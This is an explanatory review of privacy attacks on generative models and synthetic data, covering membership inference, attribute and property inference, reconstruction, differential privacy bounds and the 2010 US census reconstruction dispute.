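# Why membership inference alone understates privacy risk in generative models: attribute inference and fingerprinting

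## Membership inference and the other attacks on generative models

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate real ones. An organisation with sensitive records, such as a hospital or a census office, trains a generative model on them, draws new records from the model and shares those in place of the originals. The United Nations, the Royal Society and the OECD have all promoted the practice as a way to protect privacy, and governments in the US, the UK and Israel have begun to use it for census data (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026, *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*). Releasing the new records looks safe because they describe nobody in particular.

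A generative model (or generator) can reveal more about its training data than its owner intended, and researchers use attacks to measure how much. The most common is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a given record, or a given person's data, was in the training set. Other attacks try to infer a hidden fact about one person, behaviour that identifies a user, or a confidential figure about the whole dataset. Developers often call a generator private because membership inference fails against it, but these other attacks may still succeed.

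### Training a generator and releasing its output

Suppose a hospital has a table of 10,000 cancer patients, one row each, and a recording of its internal network traffic, and it trains a generative model on each. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its output follows the statistical patterns of the real data. For the table, these are the spread of ages, the frequency of each diagnosis and how the two vary together. The hospital can then sample the model as often as it likes. If the model overfits, meaning it fits the data too closely, it gives extra probability to the particular patients in the table and not just to patients like them. Most of the attacks below exploit overfitting.

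The hospital can then publish a fixed synthetic dataset and keep the model private, let outsiders query the model to draw their own samples, or release the model's weights. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that between 2018 and 2022 vendors mostly produced one dataset and discarded the model, whereas current products let customers work with the model directly and generate unlimited data. Network operators are more cautious, and Jin, Hè and Apostolaki (2025), in *Assessing User Privacy Leakage in Synthetic Packet Traces*, treat releasing a finite dataset as normal practice. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023) also advise withholding the model, and add that the amount of data released matters because their attacks improved as the synthetic dataset grew.

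A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its loss on any record (a number for how badly the model predicts the record) and the gradient (the change that further training on the record would make to the weights). A black-box attacker sees only outputs, which give poorer signals. *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of network traffic generators, used loss and gradient size in the white-box case but had to rely on perplexity (how unlikely a sequence is under the model) or an image reconstruction error in the black-box case. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey that puts privacy attacks into one formal framework, uses the term grey-box for access between these two, where the attacker knows, for example, the architecture but not the weights.

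Researchers use these labels inconsistently, so it is safer to check what the attacker actually has. In *Synth-MIA*, a software library for auditing synthetic tables, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that some authors use "black-box" for an attacker who has only a synthetic file, while others call that "no-box" and reserve "black-box" for an attacker who knows more about the model.

### A membership attack step by step

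Suppose an insurer has the hospital's synthetic cancer data and an application from a new customer. If the insurer can infer that her record was in the training table, it learns that she has probably had cancer, which can hurt her even if the release doesn't name her.

Researchers measure a membership inference attack with a game. They train a model on a random sample, then toss a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker guesses which it is. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the game for classifiers, models that assign a label to an input. The steps are easier to follow for classifiers than for generators.

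The attacker needs a signal, a quantity that tends to differ between members and non-members. Loss is the obvious one, because training lowers it on the training records. In the simplest attack, which Yeom and colleagues described in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), the attacker picks one threshold and calls every record with a lower loss a member. A single threshold misclassifies some records because they differ in difficulty. A typical patient's record gets a low loss whether or not it was in the training table, and a very unusual one may get a high loss even if it was.

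Shadow models deal with this. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced them: the attacker trains imitations of the target model on data of the attacker's own choosing, and therefore knows exactly which records each imitation has seen. Shokri and colleagues used the imitations' outputs to train a second model that separates members from non-members. Carlini and colleagues went further and calibrated the test to each record. Their Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, runs as follows:

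1. Train many shadow models, half with the target record in the training data and half without it (they used 256 in most experiments).
2. Record the confidence $p$ that each shadow model assigns to the record's correct label, and convert it to $\log(p/(1-p))$, which makes the values roughly bell-shaped.
3. Fit one bell curve to the "in" models and another to the "out" models.
4. Query the real model, and compute the score: the likelihood of its answer under the "in" curve divided by the likelihood under the "out" curve.
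5. Call the record a member if the score exceeds a threshold.

If the "in" models cluster around a confidence of 0.9 on a record and the "out" models around 0.6, a confidence of 0.88 from the real model is strong evidence of membership. For an easy record, where both groups cluster around 0.9, the same score is no evidence of membership.

The insurer has only a file of artificial records and no confidence values to query. Van Breugel and colleagues replace the shadow models with reference data, real records that the attacker has obtained independently from the same population. The score for a record $x$ is

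$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{p_G(x)}{p_R(x)}$$

where $p_G$ is the density of synthetic records around $x$ and $p_R$ is the density of real ones. Say that patients with the applicant's combination of age, district and diagnosis make up 0.1% of the reference data but 0.5% of the synthetic data. Her score is 5, and the excess suggests that the generator has overfitted to somebody like her, possibly to her. Earlier attacks used the numerator alone, so they could not tell an overfitted record from a merely common one. The ratio has a further merit: if the hospital records tumour size on a logarithmic scale, both densities change by the same factor and the score stays put.

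There are many other scores, including distance to the nearest synthetic record. Ward and colleagues ran several attacks on 48 datasets and nine generator designs and found that none was always the best. They therefore recommend running many attacks and reporting the result of the most successful one. Although a successful attack demonstrates a leak, a failed one doesn't rule one out, because an attack using a different score might have succeeded.

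The target can also be larger than a record. Salem and colleagues separate record-level membership from user-level membership, where the attacker wants to know whether a person's data as a whole went into training. The two are the same for the hospital's table but differ on its network, where one nurse's workstation may open thousands of connections in a day and the attacker may care about the nurse rather than any single connection.

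### Why average accuracy misleads

Average accuracy, the natural way to report a membership attack, can hide the exposure of a few people. It is the share of correct guesses when half the records are members, so blind guessing scores 50%. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but among the hospital's 10,000 patients, attack A exposes ten with certainty, while attack B gives nobody grounds to act on any guess.

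Real attacks show the same split. On a standard image classifier, the simple loss attack was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the clearest members, it was right only 48% of the time. The attack was therefore useless for identifying members, although it recognised non-members well.

Carlini and colleagues therefore report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the share of members an attack identifies while misclassifying almost no non-members as members. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, this measure ranks the attacks quite differently from average accuracy. One earlier attack, which makes confident guesses only about outliers, ranks last on accuracy but second on this measure.

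| Attack | Average accuracy | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Single loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models with one classifier (Shokri and colleagues) | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Outliers only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA (Carlini and colleagues) | 63.8% | 8.4% |

Suppose an attack as strong as the one in the last row were run on the hospital's 10,000 patients and 10,000 outsiders. It would correctly flag 840 patients and wrongly flag ten outsiders, which is a serious breach. But the share of flagged people who are patients depends on whom the attacker tests. An insurer who screened a million residents, 10,000 of them patients, would correctly flag the same 840 but wrongly flag 990 others.

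The few exposed people are more likely to come from some groups than others. Van Breugel and colleagues trained a generator on about 40,000 heart failure patients and found a small cluster who took a particular type of blood pressure drug. Their attack worked markedly better on this minority than on patients overall. Most of the older attacks they compared it with made the minority appear less at risk.

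### Attacks with other targets

Attribute inference means guessing an unknown value in a person's record from the values already known and the released synthetic data. An employer who knows a patient's age, postcode and admission date might use the synthetic data to guess her HIV status. Some of these guesses would succeed without the synthetic data, or just as often for people whose records were not used to train the model. An attack's success rate therefore means little without a baseline, and researchers disagree about which baseline to use.

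Property inference concerns the training set as a whole. A rival hospital might work out from the synthetic table what share of patients came back with complications, a figure the hospital that supplied the data has never published. This can do damage even if no patient is identifiable. Carlini and colleagues cite a security example in which a classifier trained on bitcoin logs revealed whether the machines that produced the logs had been patched against two well-known processor flaws.

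Fingerprinting means recognising a device, program, website or user by regularities in its data, without a name or address. *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), guidance from the Internet Architecture Board, defines the term for devices and applications. Work on network traffic has since extended it to the sites people visit and to the people themselves. Someone with the hospital's synthetic traffic might identify a model of infusion pump from the size and timing of its packets, even though the hospital had replaced every address.

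Data extraction means making a generator reproduce pieces of its training data verbatim. An outsider might sample the hospital's traffic generator until it produced the hardware address of a real computer on the ward. Reconstruction is the broader term for rebuilding training records, or their hidden columns, from a release. An analyst might combine many synthetic tables to work out one patient's complete row, even though no synthetic row copied it. In the most extreme version that Salem and colleagues formalise, the attacker knows every training record except one and has to rebuild the last.

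The terminology in the literature is less consistent than this. Tran and colleagues use "attribute inference" both for attacks that reveal the composition of a training set and for attacks that reveal an internet user's age group or career stage. A defence against one may do nothing against the other. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists property inference separately in its taxonomy of attacks. Below, attribute inference always concerns one individual's record, and property inference concerns facts about a dataset.

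### Advantage and differential privacy

A raw success rate is hard to interpret when some guesses are easy. If 70% of the patients are non-smokers, an attacker who always guesses "non-smoker" is right 70% of the time and has learned nothing from the release. Salem and colleagues correct for this with the advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{success} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

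The baseline is the attacker's success rate without the release. If that rate is 70% on the smoking question and the release raises it to 85%, the attacker's advantage is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5, halfway between no gain and a perfect attack. In the membership game the baseline is one half, so the formula simplifies to twice the success rate minus one. Advantage makes different attacks comparable, but it is still an average, so it doesn't distinguish attack A from attack B above, which both have an advantage of 0.001.

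Differential privacy approaches the matter from the defender's side. It is a property of the training procedure and not of any particular output. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit, and for every set of possible outputs $S$,

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

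This means that adding or removing one unit can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a tiny allowance $\delta$. Developers achieve this by adding noise during training. The guarantee holds for any later use of the model, and Ganev and De Cristofaro note that repeated sampling uses no further privacy budget. An attacker may still learn more from a larger sample, but never more than the bound permits.

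The link to membership inference takes one step. Let $S$ be the outputs that would lead a given attacker to say "member". With the applicant's record in the data, the left-hand probability is the attacker's true positive rate. Without it, the probability on the right is the false positive rate. So

$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, no attacker who accepts 0.1% false positives can find more than 0.27% of the members. With $\varepsilon = 10$, the bound is far above 100%, so it rules out nothing at that false positive rate. Auditors also use the inequality in reverse, to derive a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ from an attack's results. A training procedure that allowed LiRA to find 8.4% of the members at 0.1% false positives must have had an $\varepsilon$ of at least about 4.4.

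The protection that differential privacy gives depends on the unit of privacy, which is what counts as one protected item. For the patient table, the natural unit is a row. Jin and colleagues observe that traffic generators with differential privacy usually protect one packet or one flow (the packets exchanged between two endpoints in one connection). If a nurse's workstation contributes 100 flows, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ per flow (with $\delta = 0$) weakens to $100\varepsilon$ for the nurse.

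### How membership inference became the usual test

*Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) traces membership inference to a 2008 paper by Homer and colleagues, who showed how to detect one person's DNA in a pooled sample. Shokri and colleagues brought it to machine learning in 2016. They attacked models they had trained on 10,000 shopping records through Google's and Amazon's commercial services, with a median accuracy of 94% for Google and 74% for Amazon. On Texas hospital discharge data, their accuracy exceeded 70%.

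Shokri and colleagues also explained why they focused on membership. If a model uncovers a link between visible traits and a genetic disease, anyone can apply that link to anyone, including people whose data was not in the training set. Any useful model "leaks" in this sense. Membership isolates the risk a person takes on by being in the training set, beyond what could be learned about them without their data. They noted that this is close to the original aim of differential privacy.

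Early results from membership inference attacks on synthetic data looked reassuring. In a 2020 competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, no attacker beat random guessing on at least half of the datasets. Van Breugel and colleagues attribute such findings to weak attacks. Use of membership inference as a privacy test spread anyway. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues called it the "de facto standard" for checking privacy empirically, and Tran and colleagues found that the few existing evaluations of synthetic network traffic mostly used it as their only measure of leakage.

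Membership inference is appealing partly because it is easy to score. The auditor knows which records were used in training, so every guess is clearly right or wrong. The coin toss fixes the baseline at one half, so there is no need to estimate what an attacker could have guessed without the model. The result also translates directly into a statement about $\varepsilon$. Finally, membership seems to be the least an attacker could want to learn. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes it as the "most general form of data leakage" and treats attribute inference and data extraction as stronger attacks. On that view, an attacker who cannot tell whether a patient's row was in the table has little hope of recovering what the row contained.

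## What resistance to membership inference proves about other leaks

*The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) describes membership inference as "an upper bound on more severe threats", including attribute inference and reconstruction. The theorems support this for attribute inference, and for reconstruction if the membership and reconstruction attackers have the same knowledge, but not for property inference. Even where the bound holds, it refers to the best possible membership attack. An audit measures only the attacks that were actually run, so a failed membership attack doesn't by itself rule out worse ones.

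### Attribute inference

The argument is a reduction, a recipe for turning one attack into another. Suppose someone has an attack that guesses a patient's smoking status from the rest of her row and the hospital's model. Yeom and colleagues, in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turn it into a membership attack:

1. Take the full row whose membership is in question, and hide the smoking column.
2. Run the attribute attack on the remaining columns.
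3. If the guess matches the hidden value, answer "member". Otherwise, answer "non-member".

Suppose the attribute attack guesses correctly for 80% of the patients in the training table and 60% of other people from the same population. The new membership attack then has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 60%. Yeom and colleagues define attribute advantage as the gap between success on members and success on non-members, which is 0.2 here (without the rescaling in the formula above). Membership advantage is the gap between the true and false positive rates, also 0.2. The two are equal for every attribute attack, so if no membership attacker can achieve an advantage above 0.01, no attribute attacker can either.

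Converting a membership attack into an attribute attack loses some of the attacker's advantage. The attacker can pick one of the $m$ possible values at random, write it into the patient's row, and run the membership attack on the completed row. If the attack classifies the row as a member of the training table, the attacker reports that value, and otherwise reports nothing. The random pick is right with probability $1/m$, so the attribute advantage is only $1/m$ of the membership advantage. For a diagnosis column with 50 possible codes, a membership advantage of 0.5 guarantees an attribute advantage of just 0.01, assuming that the known columns and the hidden value together determine the whole row. Attackers can do better than this minimum. Yeom and colleagues also built a version that tries every value and reports the most common one for which the membership attack classifies the row as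 a member. On real data, it beat an established attribute attack by a wide margin when the model had overfitted badly.

Salem and colleagues express results like these as reductions. A reduction with constant $c$ turns any attack on one target into an attack on another with at least $c$ times the advantage. So if no attack on the second target can exceed an advantage of $p$, no attack on the first can exceed $p/c$. The protection carries over in full when $c = 1$, as in the recipe above, but the bound is useless when $c$ is very small, and they warn that such reductions can mislead.

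One of their theorems turns a membership attack into a reconstruction attack, but the guaranteed advantage is divided by the number of possible records. A table with ten columns of ten values each has ten billion possible rows, so even a perfect membership attack guarantees a reconstruction advantage of only one in ten billion. The theorem also limits membership inference when reconstruction is impossible, whereas the hospital wants a guarantee that reconstruction is limited when membership inference is impossible.

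### Reconstruction

The strongest case for the converse comes from Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*. Their attacker knows every training record except one, and has some idea of what the missing record might contain. Let $R(\alpha)$ be the highest true positive rate that any membership attacker could reach at a false positive rate of $\alpha$, on the worst possible dataset and the worst possible record. Kulynych and colleagues prove that

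$$\text{success} \le R(\text{baseline})$$

for attribute inference, reconstruction and singling out (finding a description that fits exactly one person in the data). The baseline is the best success rate the attacker could have without the release.

A baseline can stand in for a false positive rate. When the attribute attack is run on a model trained without the target's record, the model contains nothing about her in particular, so the attacker's guesses can't beat the baseline. Any correct guess is a coincidence, and it counts as a false alarm if we treat the attack as a membership test. Adding her record to the training data can raise the rate of correct guesses only as far as the best membership test allows.

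If a training procedure has $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, an attacker who could guess a patient's rare diagnosis 1% of the time without the release can guess it at most 2.7% of the time with it. An attacker who was already right half the time can be right at most 82% of the time. Whatever the baseline, the release raises the attacker's success rate by at most 46 percentage points, which is also the largest gap between true and false positive rates that any membership attacker can achieve at this $\varepsilon$.

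The bound can also be much lower than older calculations suggest. For the state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with $\varepsilon = 10.6$, a standard conversion gives a bound of more than 99 percentage points on an attribute attacker's gain. Kulynych and colleagues reduce this to 52 points in the worst case, and to less than 0.001 points for an attacker guessing at a disease that affects one person in 10,000. However, they warn that a data owner could make a release look safe by assuming an unrealistically low baseline.

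Requiring resistance to membership inference may be too strict when the only concern is reconstruction. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) describes a case in which reconstruction is much easier to prevent. In that case, resisting membership inference requires a dataset whose size grows with the number of attributes, while a weaker form of differential privacy, which protects one attribute at a time, is enough to prevent reconstruction.

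The case for an upper bound is strong when the hospital has a proven limit on $R$, which comes from analysing the noise that the training procedure adds. Running a few membership attacks gives only a lower estimate of $R$, which can't establish an upper bound.

### A release that passes the test and leaks anyway

Salem and colleagues also prove several separations, which are results showing that resistance to one attack doesn't imply resistance to another. They prove each one by constructing a release that withstands the first attack but not the second. Their main construction is simple enough to work through by hand.

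Suppose the hospital records one bit for each of its 10,000 patients, 1 if the patient had complications and 0 if not. Each patient has a 50% chance of complications. The "training algorithm" adds up the bits, and the "model" is the total, say 5,012. Three attackers try to learn something from this total.

- **Membership inference.** The attacker sees the total and one person's bit, and has to decide whether that person was a patient. Her bit changes the total by at most 1, but the total for the other 9,999 patients varies by about 50 through chance alone. Salem and colleagues prove that the advantage is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ patients, or 0.01 here.
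- **Property inference.** The attacker wants to know whether the patients came from a population with a complication rate of 50% or one with a rate of 60%. Dividing 5,012 by 10,000 gives 50.1%, and chance rarely moves this figure by more than a percentage point. The attacker is practically certain to be right.
- **Reconstruction.** The attacker knows the bits of all the patients but one, and they add up to 5,011. Subtracting gives 1, so the last patient had complications. This works every time.

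Adding more patients makes membership inference harder but property inference easier. By adding patients, the hospital could make the membership advantage as small as it liked and still reveal its complication rate.

The result depends on the release being a single number. When an organisation publishes averages for many columns, each person's data slightly affects every average, and these small effects add up. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on such averages that succeed even when the averages are very noisy, whatever the source of the noise.

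Reconstruction and property inference succeed here for different reasons. The reconstruction attacker succeeds because it knows the other 9,999 bits, which the membership attacker doesn't. Salem and colleagues call this separation counterintuitive and attribute it to the difference in capabilities. A membership attacker with the same 9,999 bits could also determine membership by subtraction. They prove more generally that if an attacker can tell which of two known candidates was the last record with probability $\gamma$, then an equally well-informed membership attacker has an advantage of at least $2\gamma - 1$. Being right 95% of the time therefore implies a membership advantage of at least 0.9. When the attackers are equally well informed, the bound on reconstruction holds again, as the result of Kulynych and colleagues would suggest.

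The bound fails for property inference even when the attackers are matched. A membership attacker looks for the effect of one person's data, while a property attacker looks for what everyone's data have in common. Differential privacy limits all the other attacks in the survey but leaves property inference possible. Suppose the hospital adds random noise to its total. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the usual formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about ten patients. That is enough to hide the difference of one patient that the subtraction trick relies on, but it shifts the estimated complication rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The noise stays the same size as the table grows, so a larger hospital would reveal its rate more precisely.

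This also happens outside toy examples. Salem and colleagues cite a network traffic classifier that Ateniese and colleagues trained with differential privacy. The classifier still revealed whether its training data included visits to Google's website. The original evidence was weak because it relied on visible differences between two trained models, but later work showed the same problem more convincingly in neural networks.

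Resistance to property inference also doesn't protect against membership inference. If the hospital published every patient's row but deleted the complications column, nobody could work out the complication rate, provided the other columns were unrelated to complications. Anyone could still look up who had been a patient.

Auditors can also confuse the two attacks. If the non-members come from a different hospital, a membership attack may succeed only by detecting which hospital supplied the training data. For a test of this kind, Salem and colleagues prove that the advantage is at most the sum of a genuine membership advantage and a property inference advantage. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the model has memorised individual patients.

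### From a successful membership test to reconstruction

*A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) shows that an attacker who designs the data distribution can use a sufficiently accurate membership test to rebuild training records. This strengthens the link between membership inference and reconstruction, but in a direction that doesn't help the hospital.

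The attacker first draws up a long list of candidate records. The training set is a random sample from this list, but the learner is not given the list. After training, the attacker runs the membership test on every candidate and keeps the ones it accepts. For 100 training records and a tolerated failure probability of around 1%, the list has a million candidates. The test needs a false positive rate of roughly one in 100 million, so that it probably raises no false alarms on the whole list. If it also accepts half of the true members, the attacker recovers about 50 of the 100 training records and probably nothing else.

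The membership test would have to be extremely accurate. For a table of 10,000 patients and the same failure probability, the list would contain ten billion candidates, so the false positive rate would have to be around one in a trillion. The LiRA results described earlier used a rate of one in a thousand. A real attacker also rarely has a list guaranteed to contain all the training records.

Levi and Dagan then apply the idea to stochastic convex optimisation, a class of learning problems in which any local minimum of the loss is also a global one. They prove that if a learner is accurate on every possible distribution and trains on about as few records as the task allows, then on some distribution an attacker can efficiently rebuild a constant fraction of its training data. This holds even if the number of possible records is exponentially large. The proof requires the number of columns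 to grow at least as the eighth power of the number of records. For 100 records this means $10^{16}$ columns, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

The attacker must also tailor the distribution to the learner because, as Levi and Dagan show, a learner with enough data could protect any one publicly known distribution by preparing a fixed answer in advance and giving it whenever the data seemed to come from that distribution. They describe their results as worst-case statements, which don't show that any particular model is vulnerable.

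A failed membership test is still not reassuring. The theorem derives a reconstruction attack from an accurate membership test, so it doesn't apply when the test fails, and reconstruction by some other route remains possible. To be reassured, the hospital would need the converse, that every reconstruction attack produces a noticeable membership attack. Levi and Dagan point out that reconstruction does settle membership for every record it outputs, but this may cover very few people. An attack that perfectly rebuilt the records of five of the 10,000 patients, and made no errors, would amount to a membership test with a true positive rate of 0.05% and an advantage of 0.0005, far too small to notice in an average over all patients.

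### What the bound needs

The hospital can apply the upper bound only if it knows how successful the best possible membership attack is. Suppose its auditors run several attacks and the most successful has an advantage of 0.01. If a better attack exists with an advantage of 0.3, an attribute attack could also reach 0.3 without violating the bound. Yeom and colleagues' method turns any such attribute attack into a membership attack that the auditors did not try.

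Weak tests miss many leaks in practice. Yao and colleagues generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets with three older types of generator. Most passed the distance-based checks that vendors use, which measure whether synthetic records are suspiciously close to training records. But proper membership attacks on unusual records often succeeded. For some records the attack's AUC exceeded 0.8, meaning it gave a higher score to a dataset generated with the record than to one generated without it more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

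Even a well-designed attack may fail for lack of data. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (2025) identifies simple settings, based on estimating an average, in which every successful membership attack needs many more samples from the population than the training set contained. An auditor with only about as many samples as the training set would find no leak in these settings, while an attacker with more samples might. The paper therefore advises caution in interpreting privacy measurements from attacks that may not be optimal.

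Domingo-Ferrer's *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) interprets the failures more optimistically. It cites a review of many membership attacks on classifiers, none of which met all four of the review's requirements: the target model isn't overfitted, the model is competitively accurate, the attack is reliable, and the attack takes a reasonable amount of computation. Domingo-Ferrer concludes that the literature may have overstated the risk of membership inference. This is a reasonable argument about how much to fear today's membership attacks, but it can't be combined with the upper bound to dismiss attribute inference or reconstruction, because the bound covers every possible membership attack, including those that take a lot of computation and those nobody has invented yet.

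The attackers' knowledge has to match as well. If the auditors give their membership attacker only a file of synthetic records, the result covers attribute attackers who have only that file. It doesn't cover someone with the model's weights, or a doctor who already knows most of the patients in the table. In the counting example, the same release gave one attacker an advantage of at most 0.01 and gave another, with different knowledge, a perfect reconstruction.

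The equality between membership and attribute advantage concerns a randomly chosen person, so a low average for one attack implies only a low average for the other. Showing that everyone is protected requires a test in which the attacker can choose the most exposed person. Yao and colleagues attacked every record in a training set of US census data, and the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on 20% of them, even though the synthetic data had passed the distance-based check.

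Finally, the bound protects only the unit of privacy that the test used. Kulynych and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on internet text, where the practical unit is often a document. A limit on what an attacker can learn from one document gives little assurance to a person whose details appear in dozens of them, just as a per-flow guarantee gives little to the nurse.

### One occupation and one disease

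Even when all these conditions hold, the bound can leave out something that many people would call a privacy leak. For example, half of all adults in a region might have a certain lung disease, compared with 90% of quarry workers. A generator trained on a large sample of health records could learn this link and nothing else about the quarry workers. It would memorise no individual, and 90% of its synthetic quarry workers would have the disease.

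An attacker who knows that a man works in a quarry looks at the synthetic data and guesses that he has the disease. The guess is right 90% of the time, whether or not his record was in the training set. The attacker's advantage depends entirely on the question and the comparison:

| What the attacker wants to know | Baseline | Success with the release | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this quarry worker's record in the training set? | 50% | about 50% | about 0 |
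| Does he have the disease? (compared with guessing from the overall rate) | 50% | 90% | 0.8 |
| Does he have the disease? (compared with quarry workers outside the training set) | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The 0.8 comes from the rescaled formula, (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5). Yeom and colleagues prove that attribute advantage can't exceed membership advantage only for the comparison with non-members, so the 0.8 doesn't contradict their theorem. They also considered using a guesser who never sees the model as the baseline, but set that aside because a model could score badly just for learning a real pattern in the population. Shokri and colleagues focused on membership for much the same reason.

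Even that alternative wouldn't necessarily produce the 0.8. In their formal definition, the guesser knows the true distribution of the population, and so already knows the link between quarry work and the disease. The advantage is 0.8 only if the attacker would otherwise have known just the overall rate. Whether that is realistic depends on what others have published about the disease. The result of Kulynych and colleagues also assumes an attacker who has every other record and could learn the link from those.

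Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025) avoid the problem in *DeSIA* by assigning everyone's sensitive value at random before they compute the release, so an attacker can't succeed by exploiting ordinary correlations. This measures what the release reveals about individuals, but it deliberately removes the pattern that made the quarry workers predictable. The dispute over the 2010 US census is mainly about which comparison is right for real data.

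The choice of baseline makes no difference to property inference. Anyone with the synthetic data can see that about 90% of the quarry workers in the training set had the disease. If all of those workers came from one company's health scheme, the data exposes a damaging figure about that company, even though the membership test found no problem.

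## The 2010 US census dispute and the baseline for attribute inference

In the quarry example, the same guess is a serious leak against one baseline and no leak against another. The US Census Bureau and its critics have argued over this point with real data since 2019, when the Bureau reported an attack on its own 2010 census. The Bureau had released tables rather than synthetic records, but the attack ended in attribute inference because it guessed the race and ethnicity of named people.

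### How the Bureau rebuilt the records and named them

The 2010 census covered 308.7 million people, and the Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about them. Many of these describe a single census block, the smallest area in census geography, which may have only one resident. To protect the tables, the Bureau swapped some households with similar households elsewhere before tabulating the data, and it published counts instead of individual records. Its rules for releasing individual records were much stricter. They allowed only a 10% sample and no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people.

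The stricter rules achieve little if anyone can turn the counts back into records. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this for a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama. According to one table, the block has a single man aged 67 to 69. According to others, it has four White residents, twelve Black residents, nobody of any other race and no Hispanic residents. A table of only the White residents also includes one man aged 67 to 69. He must be the same man, so one of the records is for a non-Hispanic White man of that age. Similar reasoning determines the other 15 records, and no other set of 16 fits all the tables.

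Larger blocks need software, so the researchers wrote every published count as an equation about how many residents of each type a block contains, then used a commercial solver to find whole numbers that satisfied all the equations. From 34 of the published tables they recovered a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for every person in the census.

To attach names, an attacker needs a list of people with their addresses, sexes and birth dates. The attacker matches each rebuilt record to someone on the list with the same block, sex and age, and assumes that person has the record's race and ethnicity. In a court filing, *Declaration of John M. Abowd*, the Bureau's chief scientist reported results for two lists (Abowd, 2021). With marketing databases from around 2010, the attack linked records to 138 million people and was right about 52 million of them, a precision of 38%. The other list came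 from the census itself, to imitate an attacker with excellent data, such as another government agency. With that list, the attack linked records to 238 million people and was right about 179 million, a precision of 75%. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, precision rose to 72% with the marketing data and 97% with the census list.

The Bureau's policy committee judged these rates unacceptable, and the Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census.

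### Random records and majority guesses

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never compared its results with what chance alone would produce. They focused mainly on the reconstruction step, where 46.5% of the reconstructed records matched a real resident on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity.

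One simulation filled 10,000 blocks of realistic sizes with people whose ages and sexes followed the national distribution. New combinations of age and sex, drawn at random, matched someone in a given block 52.6% of the time on average. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block is right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Census Bureau's match rate of 46.5%, even though the simulation never used a block's age tables.

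The simulation did much worse in small blocks. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, random combinations matched on age and sex only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau's records matched on all the variables just over 20% of the time. Abowd and colleagues also object to how the simulation counts matches. If a block has one woman aged 30 and the simulation draws three, all three count. The Bureau's procedure removes a resident from the pool once a record matches her, so only one would count.

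Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, made a simpler and more damaging comparison by guessing that each person had the most common race and ethnicity on their block, which requires only an address. The guess was right 75% of the time and covered 98% of people. The Bureau's attack had the same precision but covered only 85% of people, and it also needed each person's age and sex.

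Francis got this result from a version of the 2010 data that the Bureau had protected with its new 2020 method. Either the new method fails to protect people, or a guess like this isn't a privacy violation. Francis argued that it isn't a violation and called it a "non-attack". The Bureau's handbook describes a similar case as acceptable. In its example, anyone who knows that Bob lives in Montana, where 89.4% of respondents were White, can guess his race with some confidence.

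Muralidhar (2022) separately objected, in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each would assign different identities to the records. If so, the Bureau had simply picked one of them.

### The Bureau's answer

Abowd and colleagues published their final analysis in *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2025. It answers Muralidhar by calculating how much two reconstructions of a block can differ if both fit the tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, they can't differ at all if ages are grouped as in the block tables. Nationwide, no alternative reconstruction could differ in more than 20.1% of records.

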